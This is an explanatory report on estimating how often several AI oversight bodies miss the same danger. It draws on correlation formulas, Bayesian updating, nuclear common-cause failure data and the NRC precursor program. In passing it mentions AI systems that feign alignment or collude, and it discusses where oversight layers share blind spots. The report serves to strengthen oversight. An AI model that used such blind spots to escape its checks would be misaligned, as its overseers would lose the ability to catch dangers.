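# Data for estimating how often AI oversight bodies miss the same danger

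## What is being estimated, and why there are no direct data

AI oversight means finding dangers in an artificial intelligence system early enough to act on them. The companies that build the most capable systems run their own safety teams. Outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, test models by arrangement with those companies, as do two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Auditors check a company's claims and practices against a standard, and regulators enforce legal duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025. It found that companies took part voluntarily and that most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user, and depended on the companies' goodwill even for that.

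Anyone who relies on several checks assumes that if one misses a danger, another will catch it. How reasonable that assumption is depends on how often the checks miss the same danger.

Here, an oversight body is any organisation or team whose task includes finding dangers in an AI system. A body misses a danger if the danger is real and the body was in a position to find it but did not do so in time. A joint miss occurs when two or more bodies miss the same danger. The conditional miss probability is the chance that a second body misses a danger, given that the first has missed it.

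Anyone counting misses first has to decide what "in a position to find" means. Suppose a danger shows up only in a model's internal workings, and an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. On a strict reading, the evaluator was never in a position to find the danger, so this does not count as a miss. For the public, the result is the same as a miss. The strict reading therefore makes oversight bodies with poor access look more protective than they are.

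### The arithmetic of two bodies

Suppose that a company's safety team and an outside evaluator each miss 20% of the real dangers in the systems they both review. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, then 4% of the dangers (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which covers layered security controls, gives the same multiplication rule for any number of layers and warns that it holds only if the layers fail independently. It also makes the fair criticism that in this field "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

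The correction for dependence needs one more number, the correlation coefficient r. Score each body 1 for a danger it misses and 0 for a danger it finds, and r is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the two bodies miss exactly the same dangers. With miss rates p1 and p2,

joint miss = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

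and dividing the joint miss rate by p1 gives the conditional miss probability. Lenders use this formula to work out the chance that two borrowers will default together, and HKUST's *Default correlation*, a set of university lecture notes on credit risk, derives it for that case. The algebra does not change when the borrowers become reviewers.

For the two bodies above, a correlation of 0.3 gives a joint miss probability of 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.088. Both bodies therefore miss 8.8% of dangers, more than twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The second body misses 0.088 / 0.2 = 44% of the dangers that the first misses, so it finds only 56% of them, compared with 80% of dangers overall.

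According to the lecture notes, correlation can matter much more when the individual probabilities are very small. The table shows this for two bodies with equal miss rates.

| Correlation r | Joint miss, each body misses 20% | Conditional miss probability | Joint miss, each body misses 1% | Conditional miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 28% | 0.11% | 11% |
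| 0.3 | 8.8% | 44% | 0.31% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68% | 0.60% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

At r = 0.3, the weak pair's joint miss rate is 2.2 times what it would be if the two bodies were independent, and the excellent pair's is about 31 times. When both bodies are good, nearly all of the remaining joint miss rate comes from dependence, and the probability that one body misses a danger the other has missed is close to r.

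Two bodies can miss the same dangers without communicating. The lecture notes model this with a background variable that affects every borrower, such as a recession. Given the state of the economy, each borrower defaults independently. For oversight, the variable might be how hard a danger is to detect. Suppose 80% of dangers are easy and each body misses 5% of them, while 20% are hard and each body misses 80% of them. Each body's overall miss rate is again 20%. Although the bodies are independent within each kind of danger, they both miss the same 13% of all dangers. The conditional miss probability is 65%, because 80% of the dangers that one body misses are hard.

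Oversight bodies can also miss the same danger through contagion. In credit contagion, one firm's default causes others to default. The equivalent among oversight bodies would be an evaluator who reads a clean report from the developer and then looks less hard. Where the reviewers are AI systems, they may also run on the same underlying model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) rates this as strictly worse than the older problem of redundant software, in which separate programmers happened to make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites experiments in which even different models failed the same tests far more often than independence predicts. The section on measured shared errors covers these experiments.

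With three or more bodies, knowing the correlation between every pair is not enough to determine how often all of them miss the same danger. If three bodies each miss 20% of dangers and every pair jointly misses 8.8%, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 0 to 8.8%. If their misses were fully independent, it would be 0.8%. Most of the existing evidence is about pairs, so any estimate for a whole system of oversight depends on a further assumption about how the pairs combine.

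### What a further layer is worth

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment techniques, the methods developers use to try to make an AI system behave as they intend. It starts from defence in depth, the principle of using several safeguards so that safety survives the failure of some of them. The paper compares a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all fail together is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, ten times the failure rate of the single technique.

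The true figure presumably lies between these two extremes, but they are so far apart that knowing this helps little. If some shared condition defeats all ten techniques at once in one case out of a thousand, the chance of joint failure is at least 0.1%, which is ten million times what it would be if the techniques failed independently. Engineers call this kind of joint failure a common-cause failure.

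To see how much the techniques' weaknesses overlap, Dung and Mai used arguments to judge whether each of seven techniques might fail under each of seven conditions. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capability, a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims, collusion between AI systems, and training that generalises in dangerous ways to new situations. They found almost the same weaknesses in three techniques that take few resources to apply: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. All three might fail under the same five conditions. They judged that six of the seven techniques might fail because of dangerous generalisation.

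In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside an AI system that go with concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the paper's grid that defeats both methods.

The grid gives no estimate of how often oversight bodies miss the same danger. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the grid's entries are judgements, not measurements. Some entries do not match the text. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification, in which a human splits a hard task into easier pieces for weaker AI systems, may be prone to deception and collusion, but the grid marks it as prone to neither. Calculating a correlation coefficient from shared weaknesses would also require data on how often each condition occurs and the chance of failure when it does. The analysis leaves out safety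 evaluations and governance controls, which make up most of what oversight bodies do.

The argument applies to oversight bodies much better than the grid does. They conclude that research should often favour a technique whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other techniques over one that fails less often but in the same places. The same applies to choosing a second oversight body. Suppose the developer's team misses 20% of dangers. One candidate misses only 10%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the developer's, perhaps because it uses the developer's own tests. Another misses 25%, independently of the developer. The formula gives a joint miss rate of 9.2% with the first candidate and 5% with the second, so choosing the less accurate reviewer leaves about half as many dangers undetected.

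### Why nobody can simply count

A direct estimate would need a list of real dangers that records which bodies looked for each one and which found it in time. No such public list seems to exist, and one would be hard to compile from current reporting. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published reports on their models often leave out how an outside test worked, and sometimes do not name the evaluator. Most evaluations run under confidential contracts.

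Published evidence is skewed towards dangers that were caught. According to the same survey, pre-release testing by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. Cases where the developer had overlooked the problem belong in the estimate, because a second body caught what the first had missed. But dangers that both bodies miss go unreported, at least until they do harm. A tally of published cases would therefore put the conditional miss probability near zero whatever its true value.

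Databases of AI incidents record harms that happened. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) checks 480 incidents against several regulatory frameworks and reports that 47 of them (9.8%) breached two or more. For any two frameworks, only 2.2% to 11.3% of the incidents that breached either one breached both. These figures don't measure how often oversight bodies miss the same danger, because a framework is a set of rules, and an incident that breaches two sets of rules may have happened where no body was looking, or where one was looking and did raise the alarm. The low overlap does not show independence either, although two bodies that each independently missed 10% of dangers would have an overlap of 5.3% by this measure, which is within the reported range. A joint miss rate must also count the dangers that somebody found in time, and those never become incidents.

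The remaining argument is flawed in two ways. It is an argument from silence, that joint misses must be rare because several bodies have been checking advanced AI for some years and no catastrophe has got past them.

The first problem is that most reviews may have had no danger to find. Suppose two bodies have each reviewed the same 30 systems, with no joint miss. If only 3 of the systems held a real danger (one each), only those 3 reviews could have produced a joint miss, so the denominator is 3. The 95% upper limit on the joint-miss rate is the rate p that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no joint misses in n cases: (1 − p)^n = 0.05. With n = 3, the limit is 63%, so the clean record rules out very little. Counting all 30 reviews would wrongly lower the limit to 9.5%.

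With three real dangers and two bodies that each miss 20%, independent bodies would produce no joint miss 88% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 the figure is 76%, and even with identical blind spots it is 51%. A clean record therefore hardly separates the best case from the worst. Pushing the upper limit on the joint miss rate below 8.8% would take 33 real dangers without a joint miss, and pushing it below 4% would take 74. If one review in ten has a danger to find, that means 330 and 740 reviews.

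A missed danger also may not have caused harm yet. A model may have a dangerous capability that no one has tried to use, or a flaw that appears only in circumstances that have not come up. If one joint miss in ten has so far led to visible harm, then even 33 real dangers with no visible harm would rule out only joint-miss rates above about 87%.

Both corrections need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether the danger was present. The 3 in the example was an assumption. For real systems, nobody knows this number, and the bodies most likely to supply it are the ones whose misses are being estimated.

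### Updating on a few cases

An upper limit from three cases is valid but not very useful, because it ignores everything else people know. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge in a prior, the probability distribution the analyst gives the unknown rate before seeing the new evidence. The analyst then uses the evidence to update the prior, and the updated distribution is called the posterior.

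The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is the convenient choice for a rate between 0 and 1. Its mean is a / (a + b), where a can be read as the weight of earlier experience with joint misses and b as the weight of earlier experience without them. After k joint misses in n cases, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

Suppose an analyst starts with a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has a mean joint-miss rate of 10%, and then observes the three real dangers from the example with no joint miss. Her posterior is Beta(1, 12). Its mean is 7.7%, only slightly below the prior mean, and she is 95% sure that the rate is below 22%. If one of the three had been a joint miss, the posterior would have been Beta(2, 11), with a mean of 15%, about twice as high.

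A colleague who claims no prior knowledge starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely. The same three cases, with no joint misses, take him to Beta(1, 4), with a mean of 20% and a 95% upper bound of 53%. His estimate differs from hers because their priors differ, and three cases are too few to bring the estimates together. A hundred cases with five joint misses would bring them close, with a mean of 5.5% for her and 5.9% for him.

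The rule also applies to the conditional miss probability, but then only the dangers that the first body missed count as cases. If that body misses 20% of dangers, it takes five times as many dangers to get the same number of cases.

While cases are this scarce, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so the prior should be based on evidence. The closest thing to a direct record comes from nuclear engineering, where analysts have counted for decades how often redundant components fail together. They express the result as alpha factors, each of which is the share of failure events in which exactly a given number of components in a group fail at once. The US nuclear regulator also scores near misses at reactors by how close each came to an accident, which shows how to learn from events that did no harm. More closely related evidence comes from the AI incidents of 2026, from cases in which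 evaluators reached different verdicts on the same model, and from experiments in which researchers knew the right answers and could measure how far the errors of programs and AI judges overlapped. Medicine, aviation and finance have had oversight bodies for much longer, and some of the dangers those bodies jointly missed led to disasters that were later investigated. Structured expert judgement can then supply the starting values of a and b and the fraction of a case that each piece of indirect evidence should count as.

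## The nuclear database of failures with a shared cause

Nuclear plants keep spares of most things they need in an emergency. If the electricity grid fails, for example, two or more diesel generators can run the safety equipment. But the spares are little help if the same problem stops them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, have therefore kept a database since the late 1990s of cases in which redundant parts failed together from one cause. Its entries go back to 1980, and it is probably the most complete attempt anywhere to estimate dependence between failures from records.

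### From a plant report to two weights

US plants must report significant events to the NRC, and the operators' own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), collects reports of failed components. The laboratory's analysts search both sets of reports for common-cause failures (CCFs). *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2021) lists four conditions for an entry. Two or more components in the same system of the same plant must have failed or degraded. The failures must have come close enough together to put the safety task in doubt. They must have a single shared cause, and some link must have exposed the other components in the group to it too. The cause must not be the failure of equipment outside the components' boundary.

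Analysts need the last condition because they model outside equipment separately, but it would exclude many failures from a count of AI oversight failures. If two evaluators both miss a danger because the developer gave them the same restricted access, the nuclear rules would probably treat that as a failure of access and leave it out. Analysts must also judge what counts as outside equipment. The database includes a 1999 event in which one blown fuse stopped two pumps in a group of four, so the analysts evidently treated the fuse as part of the pumps.

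In a 1998 entry, two emergency diesel generators failed to start because of faulty relays. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Schroeder and Smith, 2018) lists the event under the emergency power system as a failure to start in a group of two, with the cause coded "component" and the degree coded "almost". The event's impact vector is (1.8, 0.1), which gives it a weight of 1.8 as a failure of one component and 0.1 as a failure of two.

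Three kinds of score between 0 and 1 produce those weights. Each component gets a degradation value, with 1 for outright failure. The event as a whole gets a timing factor, which is lower when the failures were further apart, and a shared-cause factor, which is lower when the analysts are less sure that one cause lay behind both. Let p and q be the two degradation values and s the timing factor times the shared-cause factor. For a pair,

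weight for two failing together = s × p × q

weight for one failing alone = s × [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] + (1 − s) × (p + q)

The first part of the second line covers a shared event that disabled only one component. The rest covers the possibility that there was no shared event, only two separate failures.

The entry (1.8, 0.1) is possible only if both generators failed outright, which makes p and q 1, and s is 0.1. The analysts therefore counted a case in which neither generator started as one tenth of a joint failure, either because the failures were some time apart or because they doubted that the cause was shared. The vector doesn't show which. If they had scored both timing and shared cause at 1, the entry would have been (0, 1). Ma and Kvarfordt give the vector (0.81, 0.18, 0.01) for three degraded components, which fits one outright failure and two components scored at 0.1. That event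 counts as one hundredth of a triple failure.

Two analysts at the laboratory check each event. A risk analyst then compares the results with experience, and finally outside experts, usually from an association of plant owners, review them. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors and Causal Alpha Factors*, still describe the coding as subject to engineering judgement, because analysts can read the same report differently.

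### From weights to an alpha factor

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, give the formula for the alpha factor of k failures in a group of m components:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the sum of the weights for k components failing, and n_1 includes every ordinary single failure.

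For 1997 to 2015, Ma, Schroeder and Smith count 268 common-cause events and about 7,493 independent failures. Of the 268, 56 were complete, meaning that every component in the group failed outright, at effectively the same time and from a cause the analysts were sure was shared. The other 212, or 79%, were partial, like the generators. Complete failures made up 34 of the 61 events in pairs of components, but only 2 of the 63 in groups of four.

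Most of the events happened in groups larger than two, so getting a figure for pairs takes some conversion. If two of four pumps failed, a pair picked at random from the four would contain both failed pumps one time in six, and the event therefore adds one sixth of a joint failure to the count for pairs. Converted this way, the partial events add 31.2 joint failures. The complete events add 31.1, a figure the analysts take from a fitted curve, since converting complete events directly would have created too many that never happened. In groups of three, for instance, the conversion would have added 27 complete failures to the 12 on record. The analysts also scale the independent failures down, to about 2,865, because the average group had more than five components. The result for pairs is

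α_2 = (31.2 + 31.1) / 3,042 = 0.0205

So half of the joint failures in the estimate come from events that nobody scored as a complete failure.

The alpha factor is the share of failure events in which both components fail, so it must be converted to get the chance that the second component fails given that the first has. With an alpha factor of 0.0205, about 20 of every 1,000 failure events are double failures and 980 are single ones. That makes about 1,020 failed components, of which about 41, or 4%, had a partner that also failed. The general formula for a pair is 2α_2 / (1 + α_2). This 4% is the nuclear counterpart of the conditional miss probability, apart from the small chance of two unrelated failures coinciding. For a pair of generators that each fail to start one time in a hundred, both would fail one time in 10,000 if the failures were independent. Shared causes raise this to about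 five in 10,000.

### How far the choices move the answer

The 0.0205 figure is an average over all kinds of equipment. Analysts use it as a prior and update it with the record of the particular component. The prior carries only about as much weight as 23 observed failures, so a long component record soon outweighs it. When the record is short, the prior largely determines the result, and it has changed a lot between editions. The table gives the alpha factors from each edition and the conditional chance calculated from them with the formula above.

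| Edition of the prior | Years of data | α_2, group of two | Chance that the partner also failed | α_4, group of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 guidelines | 1980–1995 | 0.0470 | 9.0% | 0.0186 |
| 2003 update | 1985–2003 | 0.0309 | 6.0% | 0.0037 |
| 2005 update | 1991–2005 | 0.0406 | 7.8% | 0.0046 |
| 2007 update | 1991–2007 | 0.0257 | 5.0% | 0.0030 |
| 2010 white paper | 1995–2005 | 0.0175 | 3.4% | 0.0038 |
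| Prior used in the 2020 update | 1997–2015 | 0.0205 | 4.0% | 0.0025 |

For pairs, the highest value is 2.7 times the lowest, and for groups of four it is more than seven times the lowest. For all eight components of a group of eight, the 1998 figure is about 72 times the 2007 one. Estimates of how often a whole set of oversight bodies misses the same danger are likely to have the same problem, because records of everything failing at once are the scarcest and the estimates have to rely on modelling assumptions instead.

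The new prior is about half the 2005 one, but it is doubtful that this reflects a fall between the two periods, as Ma and Kvarfordt treat it. The 2010 white paper applied the new prior's procedure to data from 1995 to 2005 and got 0.0175, slightly lower than the figure for 1997 to 2015. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder add that nobody published the details of the earlier procedure, so we can't tell how much of the halving came from the change in method and how much from changes at the plants.

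They also found that the five updates from 2007 to 2015 printed the 2007 prior while the software mistakenly kept using the 2005 prior, which is 58% higher for pairs. The estimates had several layers of review and the error still went out, so it looks very much like a joint miss in the previous section's terms.

Sorting the equipment by type changes the estimates about as much as changing the years does. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Atwood and Ma, 2023) splits the same 1997–2015 failures into pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else. According to the 2026 paper, the average priors for pumps, generators and the "other" group were 40–70% below the generic ones, those for valves were 20–100% above, and those for strainers were two to three times higher. Updating the priors with each component's own record narrows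 these differences, but many remain large. The 2026 paper recommends replacing the generic priors with the component-specific ones.

The alpha factor also varies with the cause of failure. For electric pumps that fail to start, the generic alpha factor for a pair is 0.0107. It is 0.0347 for failures with an environmental cause, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0152 for design faults. Three of the five cause groups are above the overall figure because most failures fall into the other two, where shared failures are rare. Ma and colleagues still prefer priors sorted by component to factors sorted by cause, partly because sorting by cause mixes dissimilar equipment.

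The highest figures are for travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. When extreme conditions plug them, the alpha factor for a pair is 0.153, which means that a plugged screen's partner was also plugged about 27% of the time. This is because screens at the same intake are exposed to the same grass and storms at the same time.

Two evaluators of one AI model are in a similar position to the screens, since they face the same hidden fault, whereas pumps mostly wear out one at a time. If any nuclear figure is a guide to oversight, the one for screens seems better than the average.

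The nuclear figure can't directly replace the conditional miss probability, because nuclear components fail far less often than reviewers are likely to miss dangers. One option is to carry over the correlation coefficient instead, which for rare failures is close to the conditional probability of failure. If two reviewers each miss 20% of dangers, a correlation of 0.04, from the average pair of components, gives a conditional miss probability of 23%, barely above the 20% expected if they were independent. A correlation of 0.27, from the plugged screens, gives 42%. Neither correlation is guaranteed to apply to AI oversight, and the gap between them is a fair indication of how little we can learn about AI from the nuclear data.

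### A record that is running out

Common-cause events have become much rarer. The 2026 paper gives the count for each period:

| Period | All common-cause events | Per year | Complete events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

These counts already reach 348 by 2011, more than the 268 events above. The query that produced the 268 left out failures of instrument settings, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

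The annual rate fell by a factor of ten, far more than the number of reactors did. This doesn't show that redundant parts have become more independent, because the alpha factor is a ratio and single failures also became rarer, from roughly 590 a year in the 1995–2005 data to about 390 a year in the 1997–2015 data.

Having so few events makes the rate hard to estimate. Two complete events in four years are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 16 years to nearly two a year. The laboratory now uses only the most recent 15 years of data, so each update drops years with many events and adds years with few. If the 2017–2020 rate continued, the window from 2011 to 2025 would hold about 75 events plus those of 2011, compared with at least 135 in the previous window. Ma and colleagues write that estimates will become increasingly difficult and that the field may need a new method.

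They planned the next update, with priors specific to each component type, for 2026. It doesn't seem to be public as of early October, and their July paper still describes it as future work. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, the official results page, lists the 2020 edition as current, but the page was last updated in May 2024.

One answer to the shortage is to pool data from several countries. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, argue that common-cause failures are so rare that no country should rely only on its own experience. Several countries began the exchange in 1994. Pooling again mixes unlike equipment, a problem that arises even within one site. The NRC's figures come from components in a single reactor unit, and the laboratory is planning a separate study of generators, pumps and strainers spread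 across neighbouring units, because specialists suspect that the link between components in different units is weaker.

### What the method needs

An alpha factor is meaningful only if the components in a group do the same job and can fail in the same way, as when two backup diesel generators can both fail to start. A developer's safety team, an outside evaluator and a regulator do different work with different access, so a miss by one isn't obviously the same kind of event as a miss by another. The closest equivalent would be several evaluators running similar tests on the same model with similar access. Such groups exist, but they are small and new.

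The record also depends on reports that plants must file. In AI, Brundage and colleagues found that participation was voluntary and contracts were mostly confidential. Some developers and governments now disclose incidents, but these are generally events that somebody noticed. No one seems to routinely report reviews that found nothing and later turned out to be wrong.

The nuclear database needs its 7,493 independent failures, because a list of only joint failures would put the alpha factor at 100%. AI oversight comes closest to having data on single failures, since the published cases tend to be dangers that one body missed and another caught. Developers and evaluators could start counting failures by recording, for every danger anyone finds, who else had looked and what they concluded.

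The joint failures would still be missing from that log, because reporting rules alone can't reveal them. Nuclear plant operators test their generators on a schedule and can see at once when one won't start. But a review that overlooked a danger reads the same as a review of a safe model. To tell which it is, someone has to know the answer beforehand, for instance by giving the reviewers a system with a deliberately planted fault.

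## The NRC's program for scoring near misses at reactors

An alpha factor describes one group of similar components, such as two pumps or four valves. A reactor's core is usually damaged only when something upsets the plant and several different safeguards then fail during the same event. The NRC runs a separate program for events that went part of the way toward core damage. Its analysts calculate how likely each event was to end in core damage, which gives them estimates even when no damage occurred. The program is worth studying closely because AI oversight also has near misses and no catastrophe.

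The program defines a precursor as an event that actually happened at a plant and could have led to core damage if further failures had followed. Analysts can't assume just any further failure. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the example of a burst reactor vessel, which would make it impossible to cool the core. If analysts could assume that failure, every event would count as a precursor.

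### How the program began

The Reactor Safety Study, completed in 1975, was the first calculation of accident probabilities for American commercial reactors. The Lewis Committee reviewed it for the NRC and recommended in 1978 that the agency make more use of what happened at plants. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the committee wanted analysts to examine significant precursors with the study's own methods. In 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC started the Accident Sequence Precursor program that summer, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004). In January 1980, the official inquiry into the accident also called for a systematic review of operating experience across the industry.

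In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. A similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators didn't recognise the symptoms. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, counts every earlier case of a stuck valve as a precursor to a possible meltdown, but adds that few reactor engineers, if any, would have believed beforehand that operators could misread a stuck valve. The NRC later scored the 1977 event at one in 1,000.

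### From a plant's report to a score

Federal rules require plants to report any departure from the basis of their licence and any failure or degradation of a safety function. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute".

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory screen the reports for events that meet certain criteria. These include a loss of outside power, the failure of a safety system, and anything else that an experienced reviewer thinks could have led to core damage. Screening removes about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst reviews the rest, often starting with a simple calculation using pessimistic assumptions. If the risk is small even under those assumptions, the analyst can drop the event. The other events get a detailed analysis using a computer model of the plant where they occurred.

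The plant model consists of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an upset, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safeguard that should respond, depending on whether it works. Some paths through the tree end in core damage. A fault tree breaks the failure of one safeguard down into the equipment failures and human errors that could cause it. To score an event, the analyst changes the model to match what happened, marking the failed equipment as failed and leaving everything else with its normal chance of failing. The analyst also estimates whether the crew could have repaired the fault or found a way around it.

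The program uses two scores:

- The conditional core damage probability applies when an upset actually occurred. It is the chance that the upset, with the faults present at the time, would have ended in core damage.
- The increase in core damage probability applies when a plant finds a fault and no upset has occurred. It is the amount by which the fault raised the chance of core damage over the time it lasted. A fault that adds 20 in a million per year and lasts three months has a score of 5 in a million.

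If an event involves both an upset and a fault, the analysts calculate both scores and keep the higher one. An event is a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000, and a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress, at one in 1,000. At many plants, a permanent loss of the normal means of removing heat from the reactor would score above one in a million. An upset at one of these plants must score at least as high as that loss to count as a precursor, which keeps routine shutdowns out of the count.

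On 21 March 2024, for example, a transformer failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, shutting the reactor down. The fire damaged a second transformer, so one of the two sets of safety equipment lost outside power and its diesel generator took over. The valves that control the water supply to the steam generators then switched to manual, and too much water went in and cooled the reactor until operators turned the valves down. The pressure fell far enough to trigger the emergency injection signal, but recovered before any water was injected.

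The analysts treated the shutdown and the loss of the second transformer as certain, then used the model to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail. The score was 6 in a million. Waterford's threshold for upsets is 18 in a million, so the fire doesn't count as a precursor. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant that July scored 4 in a million and does count, because the threshold there is lower. The precursor count can therefore include one event and leave out a riskier one.

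### When two safeguards are out together

Analysts in the program pay special attention to "windowed events", in which two safeguards are out of action at the same time. Suppose a test shows that a pump has been out of action for three months, and a pump in a different system was also out of action for three months, with the two periods overlapping by six weeks. Analysts score the six weeks with both pumps failed and the remaining time with only one failed.

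Planned maintenance complicates this, because the plant model already assumes that a diesel generator is out for maintenance 1.48% of the time. In one of the NRC's examples, a generator was unable to run for three months, during which the other was in maintenance for 15 hours. The model allows for about 32 hours in that time, so the overlap needs no special treatment. In another example the first generator was out for 15 days and the other was in maintenance for seven of them. The model allows for about five hours, so the analysts have to score the overlap separately. (The NRC's text says 2.49 hours, because it multiplies by seven days instead of 15, but the conclusion is the same.)

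In May 2024, the two trains that remove heat from the reactor after shutdown were both out of service for four minutes at Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee. One was in planned maintenance when an operator mistakenly closed a valve on the other. The overlap was too short to count as a precursor. If the operator mistook one train for the other, the maintenance caused the overlap, and multiplying the trains' separate outage rates would underestimate how often both are out at once.

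The search for such overlaps has gaps. Plants usually don't have to report the failure of one train when the other still works, so the reports leave out many of the single outages that analysts would need to match up. The analysts look back one year at most. They don't redo a finished analysis when a later report reveals an overlap, but they do consider the overlap if they analyze the later event. Inspection reports and conversations with the NRC's regional risk analysts fill some of the gaps.

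### What the scores add up to

Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Eight of the 24 yielded nine precursors, because one report covered a faulty generator that served two reactors. The program learned of the year's tenth precursor, a diesel generator failure at Waterford, through an inspection; the plant had filed no report on it. Nine of the ten precursors scored below one in 100,000, and the other had only a provisional rating.

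There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them, both starting with a loss of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, those two each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others.

A few events dominated the early years as well. The NRC lists 41 significant precursors from 1969 to 1979, not counting Three Mile Island, and their scores add up to about 1.0. A fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 contributes 0.4, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978 contributes 0.3. Risk estimates based on near misses are likely to depend mostly on a few cases and on how well the analysts scored them.

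The NRC found no increasing trend over the ten years and concludes that its oversight remains effective. The counts don't establish this, because we would also expect a steady number of recorded precursors if plants had acquired new weaknesses that neither the reporting rules nor the models cover. The agency released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026. According to a Federal Register notice (2026) published the same day, no event at a commercial reactor in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for reporting to Congress. Those criteria include significant precursors, so there were presumably none that year.

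### The dispute over the first estimate

The program's first and most controversial report, Minarick and Kukielka's *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), covered 1969 to 1979. They picked 529 of about 19,400 plant reports for detailed review and kept 169 as precursors. They combined the scores to estimate the frequency of severe core damage at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have such an accident about every four years.

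Critics compared this with the much more detailed risk calculations for individual plants. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, who give the study's range as 1.7 to 4.5 in 1,000, argued in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (1983) that such a comparison "has no meaning of itself". The study had averaged failure rates over two types of reactor, so its numbers described no particular plant. It used rough guesses for the chance of repair, such as 90% if operators could easily correct the fault from the control room and 50% if someone had to go to the equipment. It stated no uncertainties for its estimates. Plants had also fixed many of the faults since, so the record didn't represent their future risk. Basin and colleagues thought the scores good enough for ranking events, but not for estimating an absolute accident frequency.

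Their review was less independent than its title suggests. The reviewers worked for Science Applications, which had done much of the original study under contract and set up the review after outsiders criticized the results. Their objections are still reasonable, and they didn't simply defend their colleagues' figure. But the case shows how hard it is to find a qualified reviewer with no connection to the work, which is also a problem in AI evaluation.

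The program's estimate for 1980 and 1981, which used the same selection criteria, was 1.6 in 10,000, about 14 times lower. Sattison attributes the difference to more reliable systems, extra protection after Three Mile Island, and less coupling between the failures in each event. If he is right about the coupling, the drop partly reflects a change in dependence between failures, although nobody seems to have measured how much. He warns against reading long-term trends from the program's reports, because the selection criteria and the models changed repeatedly after 1981. Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996), in *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, also found the program useful but called for more care in interpreting its results.

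### Why the score can't supply the dependence

A high score is at best partial evidence that safeguards fail together. The plant models already contain common-cause parameters, such as the alpha factors, so the score partly reflects the analysts' own assumptions.

Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two diesel generators fails. The core is in danger if the other generator fails too and the operators can't restore power or cool the core some other way. We can assume a 2% chance that they can do neither. If each generator fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, the score is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. With the average nuclear figures from the previous section, the second generator fails about 5% of the time once the first has failed, so the score is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, which makes the event a significant precursor. An analyst couldn't then cite the high score as evidence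 that generators fail together, because she had already assumed this when she used the 5% figure.

Minarick and Kukielka's study was less exposed to this. They estimated the failure rate of a whole safety function, such as the emergency water supply, from observed failures and a rough count of the times it had to work. The observed failures therefore already included those with a shared cause. But they took the failure rates from the same record as the events they were scoring, and complete failures were so rare that they had to average over very different plants.

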